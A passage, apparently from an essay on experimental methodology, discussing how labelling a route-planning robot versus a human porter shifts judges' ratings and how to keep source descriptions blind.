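The label lowered the planning robot's rating by 14 points and raised the planning porter's by 5. It also raised the list-following porter's rating by 14, although he had not chosen any of his route. Judges may have been considering what a porter could do in other circumstances, which is reasonable but doesn't answer the question they were asked. Unlike the design that crosses two sources with two labels, this one never requires the researchers to lie.

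The description of how each carrier chose its route is the hardest part to keep blind. A technician can print the robot's record, but the porter can only explain what he thinks he did, and he may be wrong. The researchers would have to rewrite both descriptions in the same neutral words and check whether reading them made judges better at guessing the source.

Researchers should also ask the judges why they changed their ratings. If a judge says that robots only follow lists, she has overlooked the part of the description where this robot compared three routes. Another judge might say that the robot isn't alive, which is a new criterion that she could have proposed at the start. The researchers can add that criterion to the frame, report the verdict with and without it, and ask her whether she would apply it to a committee.
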